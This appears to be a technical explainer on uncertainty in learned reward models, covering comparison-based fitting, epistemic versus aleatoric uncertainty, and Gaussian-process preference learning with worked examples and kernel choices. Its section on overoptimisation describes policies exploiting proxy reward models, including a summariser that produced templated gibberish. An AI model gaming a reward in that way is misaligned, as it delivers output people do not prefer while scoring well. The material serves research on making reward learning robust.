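# Gaussian-process and distance-aware uncertainty for learned reward functions

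## Learned rewards and what they cannot know

A reward function assigns a number to a behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to make that number large. In a video game, the rules already define the number. Nobody can write down the function for a tidy table or a faithful summary, and simple substitutes tend to reward behaviour that satisfies the formula without achieving the intended goal. Researchers therefore fit the function to human judgements. The fitted function, now usually a neural network, is called a reward model. It takes a behaviour, such as a text or a robot's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions it passes through), and returns a score.

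Learned rewards are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person judges one option better than another. Asking for scores directly works less well. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, points out that people struggle to put a number on a robot's motion or to demonstrate the right motion on an arm with many joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Each answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same method to language. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a language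 model against the resulting reward model. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

After training, the score replaces the person's judgment. A robot that can predict its own motion can plan by scoring many candidate trajectories and executing the best. Reinforcement learning uses the score to repeatedly update the policy, the rule that determines an agent's actions or a language model's words. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without updating the policy.

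All of these uses need a separate score for each option. Some methods instead learn a preference model, which takes two options and predicts which one will be preferred. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes two drawbacks of this approach. If d numbers describe an option, the model has to learn a function of 2d numbers, and its output is the outcome of a comparison, not a reward that a planner could maximise.

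### From comparisons to a score

A comparison contains no number, so the fit needs a rule linking two scores to the chance that a person picks one over the other. The commonest is the Bradley-Terry model, which passes the difference in reward r through a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A leads by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Christiano and colleagues remark that chess ratings work the same way, since a gap in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When the options are clips, r(A) is the sum of the rewards over the steps of the clip.

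The alternative is the probit model, which descends from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of the 1920s. It supposes that a judge perceives each option's reward with some Gaussian noise added and picks whichever looks better at that moment. This gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noises. With s = 1, a lead of 1 gives Φ(1) = 0.84.

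The choice between the logistic and probit models matters mainly for large leads. With s = 1.6, the probit model also gives 0.73 for a lead of 1, and the two curves nearly coincide over the middle of the range. At a lead of 6, however, the weaker option has a chance of about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and about 1 in 11,000 under the probit, so one careless click on an obvious pair shifts a probit fit much more. Christiano and colleagues guarded against careless clicks by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

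### The missing zero

Both formulas depend on the rewards only through their difference. Adding 5 to every reward leaves each predicted probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal whether the 5 is there. For language models, the rewards are even less determined, because the two texts in a comparison normally answer the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and C can be any function of the prompt alone without changing the fit. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of a different post scores 1, the comparisons alone do not show that the first summary is better.

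Adding a constant to the reward for every response to a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because all n candidates share that prompt, but such constants can matter in other uses. A robot's reward is usually summed over steps, so a constant added to each step cancels when two clips of equal length are compared. If the agent can end an episode early, though, that constant rewards or penalises continuing, which changes the best behaviour.

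The arbitrary zero point of learned rewards also distorts uncertainty estimates. Suppose one reward model scores two summaries of a post at 2 and 1, and a second scores them at 7 and 6. Both make the same predictions when comparing the two summaries, but their scores for each summary differ by 5 points, which looks like uncertainty if it is measured by the spread between models. Developers fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, while Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses that penalty for its ensembles (sets of separately trained models) and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. Measuring uncertainty about the difference in reward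 between two answers to the same prompt doesn't require such a convention.

### Two ways of being unsure

In one Reddit post from the summarisation data, a twenty-year-old asks for tips for a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions the cycle ride and the nerves, while another leaves those out and mentions that the couple met a few days ago. Sensible readers could prefer either. Close calls are common in this kind of work, and the researchers on the project agreed with one another on only 73% of the comparisons they checked. A thousand more votes on the beach summaries would measure the split more exactly but would not remove it. Uncertainty that comes from noise or disagreement in the judgements themselves is called aleatoric.

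Another summary from the same project came from a policy that the researchers had deliberately over-optimized against an earlier reward model. The post's author wants to take up gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in a plea for help. Other samples from this policy follow the same template, whether the subject is a broken fridge or a roommate's rent. Ordinary summaries look nothing like this, so a reward model fitted to them has little basis for scoring such text. A handful of comparisons would resolve the uncertainty, because people readily see that the text is bad. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more data would reduce it.

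A predicted probability cannot separate the two cases, as a little arithmetic makes plain. Imagine the whole set of reward functions that fit the existing comparisons about equally well. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition for the outcome of a new comparison, scored 1 or 0:

total variance = variance of the predicted probability across reward functions + average variance of the outcome under each function

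The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If every plausible function predicts 0.5 for the beach summaries, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If half of the functions predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05 for the gymnastics summary against an ordinary one, the average prediction is again 0.5 and the total is again 0.25, but 0.2025 is epistemic and only 0.0475 is aleatoric. A conventional reward model is a single function from this set. If training happened to produce one from the first half, the model would output 0.95, with no indication that other plausible functions predict 0.05.

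Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested a language model acting as a judge on a task where the right answer was known exactly. The judge was not a reward model, but the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is the same. It read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, some informative and some empty, and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. A small statistical model then combined these predictions with a few actual rolls. As rolls came in, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was useless as a guide, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description held no information and 15 when it was so informative that the predictions were almost perfect.

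Published methods differ in which part of the model they treat as noisy. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, each option has one fixed reward and all the randomness is in the comparison, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each text and treat the variance as real scatter in its reward, which makes it aleatoric. This variance can be small even for a text unlike anything in the training data, so an agent cannot rely on it to detect unfamiliar texts.

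### Why errors far from the data matter most

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training set, which measures its average error on familiar inputs. An optimiser, however, picks the inputs with the highest scores, and an input can score highly because it is good or because the model has overrated it.

Suppose 1,000 candidate answers are all equally good. The reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on 990 familiar answers and 2 on ten strange ones. The root-mean-square error over the whole batch is below 0.3, which seems small. But the highest score among the familiar answers will be about 0.65 too high, and the highest among the strange ones about 3 too high, so best-of-1,000 sampling will return a strange answer nearly every time. If strange answers are also worse on average, as garbled text is, true quality falls as the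 score rises. Reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from the already altered policy, so answers that the original policy would almost never have produced can become common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave this effect its standard measurement. Because human labels are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. Overoptimisation means pushing the learned score so far that true quality stops rising or declines. For best-of-n sampling their curve is

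gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy's outputs have shifted from those of the starting policy. The peak lies at d = α/2β.

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, increasing the proxy reward would always increase the true reward on average, though by a smaller amount. They attribute the downward half of the curve mainly to inputs leaving the proxy's training distribution. They give the example that if longer answers were always better among the judged examples, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same pattern with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated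 with what people preferred.

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to whether reward models will agree on which answer is best. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size, differing only in random seeds. On data similar to their training data, the models had nearly identical accuracies (69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 for one size on the Reddit summaries). But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

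More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simplified setting the achievable gain in true reward grows at most like the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence allowed and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The log M limit arises because the data give no reason to expect an answer that appears in no comparison to be better than average, so steering towards it gains nothing. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score of the smallest proxy followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992, though plain log M did almost as well at 0.990). Over that 500-fold increase in data, √log M grows by a factor of 1.4. The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise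 by giving similar inputs similar scores, so what they learn about unseen answers depends on which inputs they treat as similar.

The common safeguard is to subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which keeps the policy near its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given divergence. It is also imprecise, because it measures distance from the starting policy, not from the judged examples, which may have come from a different source. Eisenstein and colleagues add that a developer wants the policy to move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is well supported.

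An error bar on the reward could in principle draw that line, if it stayed narrow near the judged examples and widened away from them. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note that an ordinary reward model supplies no error bar, and propose lowering the reward wherever uncertainty is high. But an error bar does not by itself make an agent cautious. Their derivation shows that guarding against the worst plausible reward lowers the score of an uncertain answer, while one natural way of averaging over the plausible rewards raises it.

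Ensembles are the most common source of such error bars, but their members can share the same mistakes. Gaussian processes, and neural networks built to preserve distances between inputs, tie uncertainty more directly to distance from the data. Their value depends on whether a reward model can detect that an input is far from the examples people judged, and whether an agent that takes account of this behaves in ways people actually prefer.

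## A Gaussian process over rewards, fitted to comparisons

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. When fitted to comparisons, it gives every behaviour an expected reward and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation depends on how similar the behaviour is to those that people have judged. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) introduced the model for general ranking problems, and Bıyık later adapted it to robot trajectories. A neural network could represent the same reward functions, but ordinary training yields only one function, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* notes, and learning a full distribution over the network's many parameters is infeasible.

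### A distribution over reward functions

Let r(x) be the reward of option x. Before anyone has made a comparison, r(x) is uncertain for every x, and a Gaussian process describes that uncertainty with two functions. The mean function μ(x) gives the expected reward, which is usually set to 0. The kernel k(x, y) gives the covariance between r(x) and r(y), so k(x, x) is the variance of r(x). By definition, for any finite list of options x₁, …, xₙ, the rewards r(x₁), …, r(xₙ) follow a joint Gaussian distribution with means μ(xᵢ) and covariances k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Since the list can contain any options, this describes uncertainty about the whole function without assuming a formula for it, such as a weighted sum of features.

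Learning the reward of one option changes the estimates for options correlated with it. Suppose two options have rewards with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the first reward turns out to be 1, the expected value of the second moves from 0 to ρ and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, the second reward has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. With ρ = 0, its mean and variance don't change.

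Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, illustrate this with an imaginary householder, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. Their kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the lengthscale, here 1.5 degrees. Temperatures one degree apart then have a correlation of 0.80, and temperatures five degrees apart one of 0.004. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 °C, the model left it open whether Alice prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40 comparisons it put nearly all the probability on 20 °C, although nobody had asked her about that pair. How far such inferences reach depends on the choice of kernel.

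For a robot, x is a short list of features of the trajectory rather than the raw trajectory. Bıyık describes a simulated car's trajectory by the car's speed, heading angle, distance to another car and distance to the nearest lane centre. The reward can be any reasonably smooth function of those four numbers, but two trajectories with the same features always get the same reward.

### Multiplying in the comparisons

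Write r for the vector of rewards of all the options that appear in the comparisons, and K for the matrix of their kernel values. With a mean of zero, the prior (the distribution before any data) is

p(r) ∝ exp(−½ rᵀK⁻¹r)

This makes a vector improbable if it gives very different rewards to options that the kernel treats as similar.

Each comparison then contributes a probit factor. Chu and Ghahramani give the noise on each option's reward a standard deviation of σ, so the s in the probit formula is √2σ:

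P(A preferred to B, given r) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √2σ)

By Bayes' rule, the posterior (the distribution after the data) is proportional to the prior multiplied by one such factor for every comparison.

If people gave numerical scores with Gaussian noise, each score would contribute a bell-curve factor. A product of bell curves is another bell curve, so the posterior would be Gaussian and a short formula would give its mean and covariance. A comparison in which A was preferred to B contributes an S-shaped factor instead, which is near 0 when A's reward is far below B's and levels off near 1 when it is far above. Multiplying a bell curve by this factor shrinks one side and leaves the other almost unchanged, so the posterior is skewed and no longer Gaussian.

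Multiplying the factors also assumes that the noise in each comparison is independent of the noise in the others. Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example where this is false: draughts in the house disturb Alice's impression of each temperature, and every comparison involving that temperature shares the same disturbance. They simulated 80 such comparisons among 16 temperatures. The ordinary model fitted the disturbances as if they were real preferences and understated its uncertainty. A version that treats the disturbances as additional unknowns avoids the mistake. The two versions give the same results when no option appears in more than one comparison.

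### The Laplace approximation

Bıyık replaces the lopsided posterior with a Gaussian centred at its peak. This is the Laplace approximation, and it starts by finding the vector r̂ that maximises

Σ log Φ((r(winner) − r(loser)) / √2σ) − ½ rᵀK⁻¹r

where the sum runs over the comparisons. If the answers are consistent, the sum alone has no maximum, because widening every winner's lead always improves the fit. The prior term holds the leads back. Chu and Ghahramani prove that finding the peak is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck on a lesser peak.

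The width of the Gaussian comes from the curvature at r̂. Let W be the negative Hessian of the log-likelihood, that is, the matrix of second derivatives of the sum above with the sign reversed. For one comparison, let z be the winner's lead divided by √2σ, and let h = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the standard bell curve. The comparison adds

w = (h² + zh) / 2σ²

to the diagonal entries of W for the winner and the loser, and subtracts w from the two entries that link them. The approximate posterior covariance is

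(K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹

An inverse covariance measures precision, so this formula adds the precision from the comparisons to the precision of the prior.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how well the rewards fit the comparisons, so W has no curvature in that direction. The comparisons therefore reduce uncertainty about the differences between rewards, but only the prior constrains their overall level.

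w also depends on how evenly matched the two options are. With σ = 1, an evenly matched pair (z = 0) gives w = 0.32, and a pair whose winner leads by three noise standard deviations (z = 3) gives w = 0.007, so confirming an obvious preference hardly reduces the variance. The variance therefore depends on how evenly matched the judged options were as well as on the distance to them, whereas in a Gaussian process fitted to numerical scores it depends on where the observations lie but not on the scores themselves.

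For new trajectories, let k* hold the kernel values between the new trajectories and the judged ones, and K₀ the kernel values among the new ones. Then

mean = k* K⁻¹ r̂

covariance = K₀ − k* (I + WK)⁻¹ W k*ᵀ

The posterior covariance is the prior covariance, K₀, minus a reduction due to the comparisons. A trajectory whose kernel values in k* are all near zero keeps its prior mean and variance.

The probability that a new trajectory x would beat a new trajectory y follows from the same quantities. With m for the predicted mean, Chu and Ghahramani obtain

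P(x preferred to y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(2σ² + v))

where v = Var r(x) + Var r(y) − 2 Cov(r(x), r(y)) is the epistemic variance of the difference in reward. The larger v is, the closer the prediction moves to one half. Bıyık uses these means and covariances to choose which pair to show the person next.

Most of the computing time goes to operations on a matrix with one row for each distinct option, and this time grows as the cube of the number of options. Adding comparisons among the same options takes little extra time. In a test by Chu and Ghahramani on 201 documents, computing time hardly changed as the number of comparisons rose from 100 to 1,000, while the time for a method based on support vector machines grew roughly as the 2.2 power of that number. The Gaussian process also predicted held-out comparisons significantly better on three of five benchmark datasets, where the largest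 difference in error rate was 12.1% against 15.3%. These tests measured only how often each method predicted the winner correctly, so they don't show whether the Gaussian process's standard deviations were accurate.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose three options, A, B and C, are so far apart that the kernel value between any two is practically zero. Each reward has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is σ = 1. At that noise level, a person shown two random options picks the better one 75% of the time. Someone then says A is better than B.

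Before the answer, A's lead over B has mean 0 and variance v = 2. Multiplying its density by the probit factor gives a distribution with mean

√(2/π) · v / √(v + 2σ²) = 0.80

and standard deviation 1.17, down from 1.41. The answer carries no information about the sum of the two rewards, which keeps its mean of 0, so the lead splits evenly. A has mean +0.40 and B has mean −0.40, each with a standard deviation of about 0.92. C stays at 0 with standard deviation 1.

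A single noisy answer therefore reduces A's standard deviation by only 8%. If the person compared A and B again, A would be preferred with probability 2/3. Against C, which nobody has judged, A would be preferred with probability 0.58. If another option, D, has a reward with a correlation of 0.6 with A's and none with B's, its mean becomes 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 and its standard deviation falls only to 0.97.

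The Laplace approximation comes close to these values. The posterior peaks at +0.36 for A and −0.36 for B, and the curvature is w = 0.26, which gives standard deviations of 0.91. The approximation is less accurate when judgements are more reliable. With σ = 0.1, the person picks the better of two random options 97% of the time. The lower half of the table shows the values for this case after the same single answer.

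| Noise σ | Method | Mean of A | Standard deviation of A | Mean lead of A over B | Standard deviation of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 1 | Laplace | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | Exact | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | Laplace | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

With little noise, the probit factor is almost a step function, close to zero for negative leads and close to one for all clearly positive leads. The prior density is higher for small positive leads than for large ones, so the posterior peaks just above zero, while most of its probability lies at larger leads. A Gaussian centred on that peak therefore has a mean less than a third of the true posterior mean. It also understates the uncertainty, because its width is based on the steep curvature near the step.

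### Better approximations and the exact posterior

Expectation propagation also produces a Gaussian, but without relying on the peak. It replaces each comparison's ramp with a Gaussian factor, then repeatedly adjusts the factors, one at a time, so that the overall mean and variance match what the true ramp would give. For a single comparison, this recovers the exact means and standard deviations in the table and misses only the lopsidedness. Bıyık acknowledges that expectation propagation is more accurate but chooses Laplace for speed. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) cites a thorough comparison of such approximations on classification tasks, which recommended expectation propagation unless a slightly longer running time is unacceptable.

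In *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2021) prove that with a Gaussian-process prior and probit comparisons, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. The rewards of any finite set of options therefore follow a skew-normal distribution, whose density is a Gaussian density multiplied by a cumulative Gaussian and rescaled to integrate to 1. A's lead over B in the worked example has this distribution.

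Its means and variances have no simple formula once there are many comparisons, so the method draws random samples. Each sampled reward is the sum of an ordinary Gaussian draw and a weighted combination of draws from a truncated Gaussian, which keeps only values consistent with people's answers. The truncated draws are the hard part, but they do not depend on the new option being evaluated, so a program can make them once and reuse them for every option.

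To measure the error of the Laplace approximation, Benavoli and colleagues generated seven noise-free comparisons from a known function of one variable. They gave both methods the same kernel settings, chosen to suit Laplace. Near the function's highest point, Laplace heavily underestimated both the mean and the spread of the true posterior. The table shows the same pattern for a consistent winner. They then used each method to search for the best input of six benchmark functions with one to six variables, with up to 100 comparisons per run. The exact posterior led to better inputs on all six and took less computing time. In their 2020 paper, they report that skew Gaussian processes also outperform expectation propagation. In the tutorial, Benavoli and Azzimonti conclude more generally that probit comparisons produce a skewed posterior, so any symmetric approximation is inaccurate.

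The approximation error matters less when human judgements are noisier. In the worked example, two people with σ = 1 would agree on two thirds of random pairs, and two with σ = 0.1 would agree on about 95.5%. The researchers who labelled Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 73%. Such data lie much closer to the upper half of the table, where the approximation is only slightly off, although errors may build up over many comparisons. The exact posterior is also exact only for given kernel and noise settings. Users normally choose those settings by maximising the probability of the observed comparisons, and the tutorial uses a Laplace approximation for that step.

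### Scoring options or modelling pairs

All these methods assign a reward to each option and treat a comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference between two rewards. A preference model instead uses a function q(x, y) of two options, which is positive when x is better. Bıyık counts the work of Houlsby and co-authors among such models and objects that they double the number of inputs and don't provide a reward for each option.

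The difference is smaller than it looks. If q(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) and r has a Gaussian-process prior, then q has one too, because a difference of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Houlsby and co-authors with deriving its kernel:

k_pref([x, y], [x′, y′]) = k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) − k(y, x′)

This is the covariance between the two differences. Under this kernel, q(x, z) always equals q(x, y) + q(y, z), and swapping the two options reverses the sign of q. The model over pairs therefore makes the same assumptions as the model over single options. Fixing the second option at some reference a recovers a reward, with q(x, a) as the score of x.

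Other kernels over pairs drop the hidden reward. In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Chau and colleagues (2022) challenge Chu and Ghahramani's assumption that a single score can rank every item. Their generalisation allows intransitive preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also find clusters of items that are comparable with one another. Bıyık's objection applies fully to such a model, because circular preferences leave a planner with no reward to maximise.

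### Fixing the zero with an anchor

A prior with mean zero already keeps the overall level of the rewards within bounds, as the worked example shows, so Chu and Ghahramani do nothing further to fix it. Bıyık instead picks an arbitrary point a in feature space and requires r(a) = 0. The kernel that does this is

k_a(x, y) = exp(−θ‖x − y‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − a‖² − θ‖y − a‖²)

where θ plays the role of 1/2ℓ². If k stands for the ordinary kernel in the first term, the second term equals k(x, a) · k(y, a).

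Bıyık argues that this "does not introduce an assumption", because any reward function can be shifted by a constant until it equals zero at a, and the shifted function encodes the same preferences. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* repeats the argument. It is correct for any single reward function, but the kernel conditions the prior on r(a) = 0 rather than shifting each function. Conditioning favours functions that were already near zero at a. Bıyık's proof that the kernel is valid relies on this conditioning, since it describes the kernel as what an ordinary Gaussian process becomes after receiving one initial data point, although nobody supplied that data point.

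Conditioning lowers the variance of r(x) from 1 to 1 − k(x, a)². At a itself the variance is zero, and at a point whose correlation with a is 0.8 the standard deviation is 0.6 instead of 1, although no one has judged anything in the area. A mere change of zero point might explain smaller error bars on individual rewards, but it could not affect differences between rewards. The anchored kernel does affect them. Before any comparison,

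Var(r(x) − r(y)) = 2 − 2k(x, y) − (k(x, a) − k(y, a))²

The last term is the reduction in variance due to the anchor. It is zero when x and y are equally similar to a. It is largest when one of them is a and the other is unrelated to a, and the variance then falls from 2 to 1.

Suppose A in the worked example is the anchor, so its reward is fixed at 0. The same answer, that A is better than B, now gives A an expected lead of 0.46 instead of 0.80, and the probability that A wins a repeat falls from 0.67 to 0.61. C is unrelated to anything judged, so it keeps its prior mean of 0, and the model gives A a 0.5 probability of beating it. That probability would still be 0.5 after A had won a thousand comparisons against other options unrelated to C. Without the anchor, each of those wins would raise A's expected reward and so its chance of beating C.

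A kernel that really does only shift the zero is available. Subtracting r(a) from every reward gives

k(x, y) − k(x, a) − k(a, y) + k(a, a)

which is the kernel of Houlsby and co-authors with the second option of each pair held at a. It leaves the variance of every difference as it was. Each score becomes a lead over a, so its variance approaches 2 far from a, where the ordinary kernel gives 1. Bıyık's kernel is also harmless if a lies far from every trajectory that the robot might consider, but its second term is then close to zero and the anchor has no effect.

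## The kernel: what the model counts as similar

Alice's answers about some temperatures changed the estimates for others because the kernel correlated their rewards. With a lengthscale of a tenth of a degree instead of 1.5 degrees, her first 19 answers would have left the estimate for 18 °C at its prior, because none of them mentioned that temperature. In the standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) write that the kernel "defines nearness or similarity". *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide, attributes almost all of a Gaussian process's ability to generalise to the choice of kernel. The developer makes that choice before anyone has compared any options, and the comparisons only partly test it.

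### Common kernels

Many kernels depend only on the distance between two options, written δ here. The kernel in Alice's example, exp(−δ² / 2ℓ²), is the squared-exponential kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel. It assumes a very smooth reward function, with derivatives of every order. Rasmussen and Williams report the statistician Michael Stein's objection that few physical processes are so smooth. Stein recommended the Matérn family, which has a second parameter, ν, for smoothness. The members that Rasmussen and Williams expect to be most useful in machine learning are

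ν = 3/2: k = (1 + √3δ/ℓ) exp(−√3δ/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: k = (1 + √5δ/ℓ + 5δ²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5δ/ℓ)

At ν = 1/2, the Matérn kernel is exp(−δ/ℓ) and the functions are continuous but jagged. At ν = 3/2 they have a first derivative, and at ν = 5/2 they also have a second. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the RBF.

Suppose someone reports one option's reward without noise. The reward variance at distance δ from that option is then (1 − k²) times its prior value.

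| Distance from the known option | RBF | Matérn 5/2 | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a lengthscale | 22% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| One lengthscale | 63% | 73% | 77% | 86% |
| Two lengthscales | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The kernel families differ close to the data, but in all of them an observation provides almost no information about points two lengthscales away, which for Alice means three degrees. A comparison provides much less information than an exact report, but its effect fades with distance in the same way. In the earlier example with σ = 1, one answer removed 16% of A's variance. It would remove 12% of the variance of an option half a lengthscale from A, 6% at one lengthscale and 0.3% at two, provided the option is unrelated to B.

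When several features describe an option, each can have its own lengthscale:

k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

Benavoli and Azzimonti use this form, called automatic relevance determination, because a feature with a very long lengthscale stops affecting similarity. Bıyık uses a single parameter θ for all features, so the units of each feature determine its weight. With speed in metres per second, heading in radians and a shared lengthscale of 1, a change of 1 metre per second would count as much as a turn of 57 degrees.

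The linear kernel works differently:

k(x, y) = Σᵢ sᵢ² xᵢyᵢ

A linear kernel is the covariance that results when the reward is a weighted sum of the features and each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance sᵢ². Under this kernel, two options can be far apart in feature space and still have perfectly correlated rewards.

### Continuing a trend or staying local

In one example, each option has a single feature x and a reward of wx, where the unknown weight w has prior mean 0 and variance 1. People give 99 reports of the reward at x = 1, each with a noise variance of 1. Each report adds 1 to the precision of w, which rises from 1 to 100, so the standard deviation of w falls to 0.1. The reward at x = 5 is 5w, so its standard deviation is 0.5.

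We can fit a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 1 to the same reports. At x = 1 the standard deviation is again 0.1. The correlation between x = 1 and x = 5 is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, so the standard deviation at x = 5 is still practically 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the reward under each model, including after 9,999 reports.

| Option | Linear, 99 reports | Linear, 9,999 reports | RBF, 99 reports | RBF, 9,999 reports |
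|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| x = 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| x = 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| x = 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear model has only one unknown, so every report narrows the error bars everywhere. Under the RBF kernel, each neighbourhood has its own unknown reward, so reports from x = 1 cannot substitute for reports from x = 5.

The linear model is confident because it assumes the trend continues. If the 99 reports average 1, it predicts a reward of 4.95 at x = 5. If the true reward levels off at 1, that prediction is too high by nearly 4, or eight of the model's standard deviations. After 9,999 reports with the same average, the error is about the same size but amounts to 80 standard deviations, because more data from the same place shrinks the standard deviation without correcting the prediction.

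A linear reward is the right assumption when each extra unit of a feature is worth as much as the last, as with the cost of a delivery robot's fuel. An RBF model would waste comparisons relearning the price of fuel at every level of consumption, and its estimate could return to zero for a route that burns far more fuel than any route people judged. Local uncertainty is the better assumption for features that have a best value or a ceiling, such as room temperature or summary length. In the example from Gao and colleagues, the proxies kept rewarding length past the point where it helped, continuing a trend that no longer held.

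Linear models do report uncertainty of one kind. *Regression*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, gives the variance of a linear model's prediction as xᵀA⁻¹x, where

A = XXᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹

Here X holds the features of the observed options, σ² is the noise variance and Σ is the prior covariance of the weights. The variance is large for combinations of features that the data never separated. Suppose the two features are an answer's length and accuracy, and both equal 1 in all 99 observed answers. With independent priors of variance 1 on the two weights, the standard deviation is 0.5 for an answer with both features at 5. It is 3.5 for an answer with length 5 and accuracy 0, because the two features' effects on the reward can't be separated using the observed answers. A linear model's uncertainty therefore rises in a new direction but can remain low for a longer step in a familiar one. The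 same applies to language reward models that put a linear layer on top of a network's internal representation.

A developer who is unsure which assumption holds can add the kernels, since Rasmussen and Williams show that the sum of two kernels is also a kernel. The reward is then modeled as a trend plus local departures from it. With the 99 reports at x = 1, the combined model has a standard deviation of 3.7 at x = 5. Further reports at x = 1 hardly lower it, because data from a single point cannot separate a slope from a local bump. Observations spread over a range of x could separate the two, and would reduce the uncertainty of the extrapolation if the trend held throughout that range.

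### Learning the lengthscale

Developers usually set the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data averaged over all the reward functions in the prior. For n numerical scores y, its logarithm is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

In the log marginal likelihood, the term containing y measures the fit to the data, while the determinant term penalises flexibility. A short lengthscale can make the predicted curve pass almost exactly through the data, but *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) gives an example in which the marginal likelihood is higher for a longer one.

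*Regression* includes a test on data simulated with a lengthscale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the lengthscale fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because the curve could bend enough to fit every point. With the lengthscale fixed at 3, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings than at either alternative.

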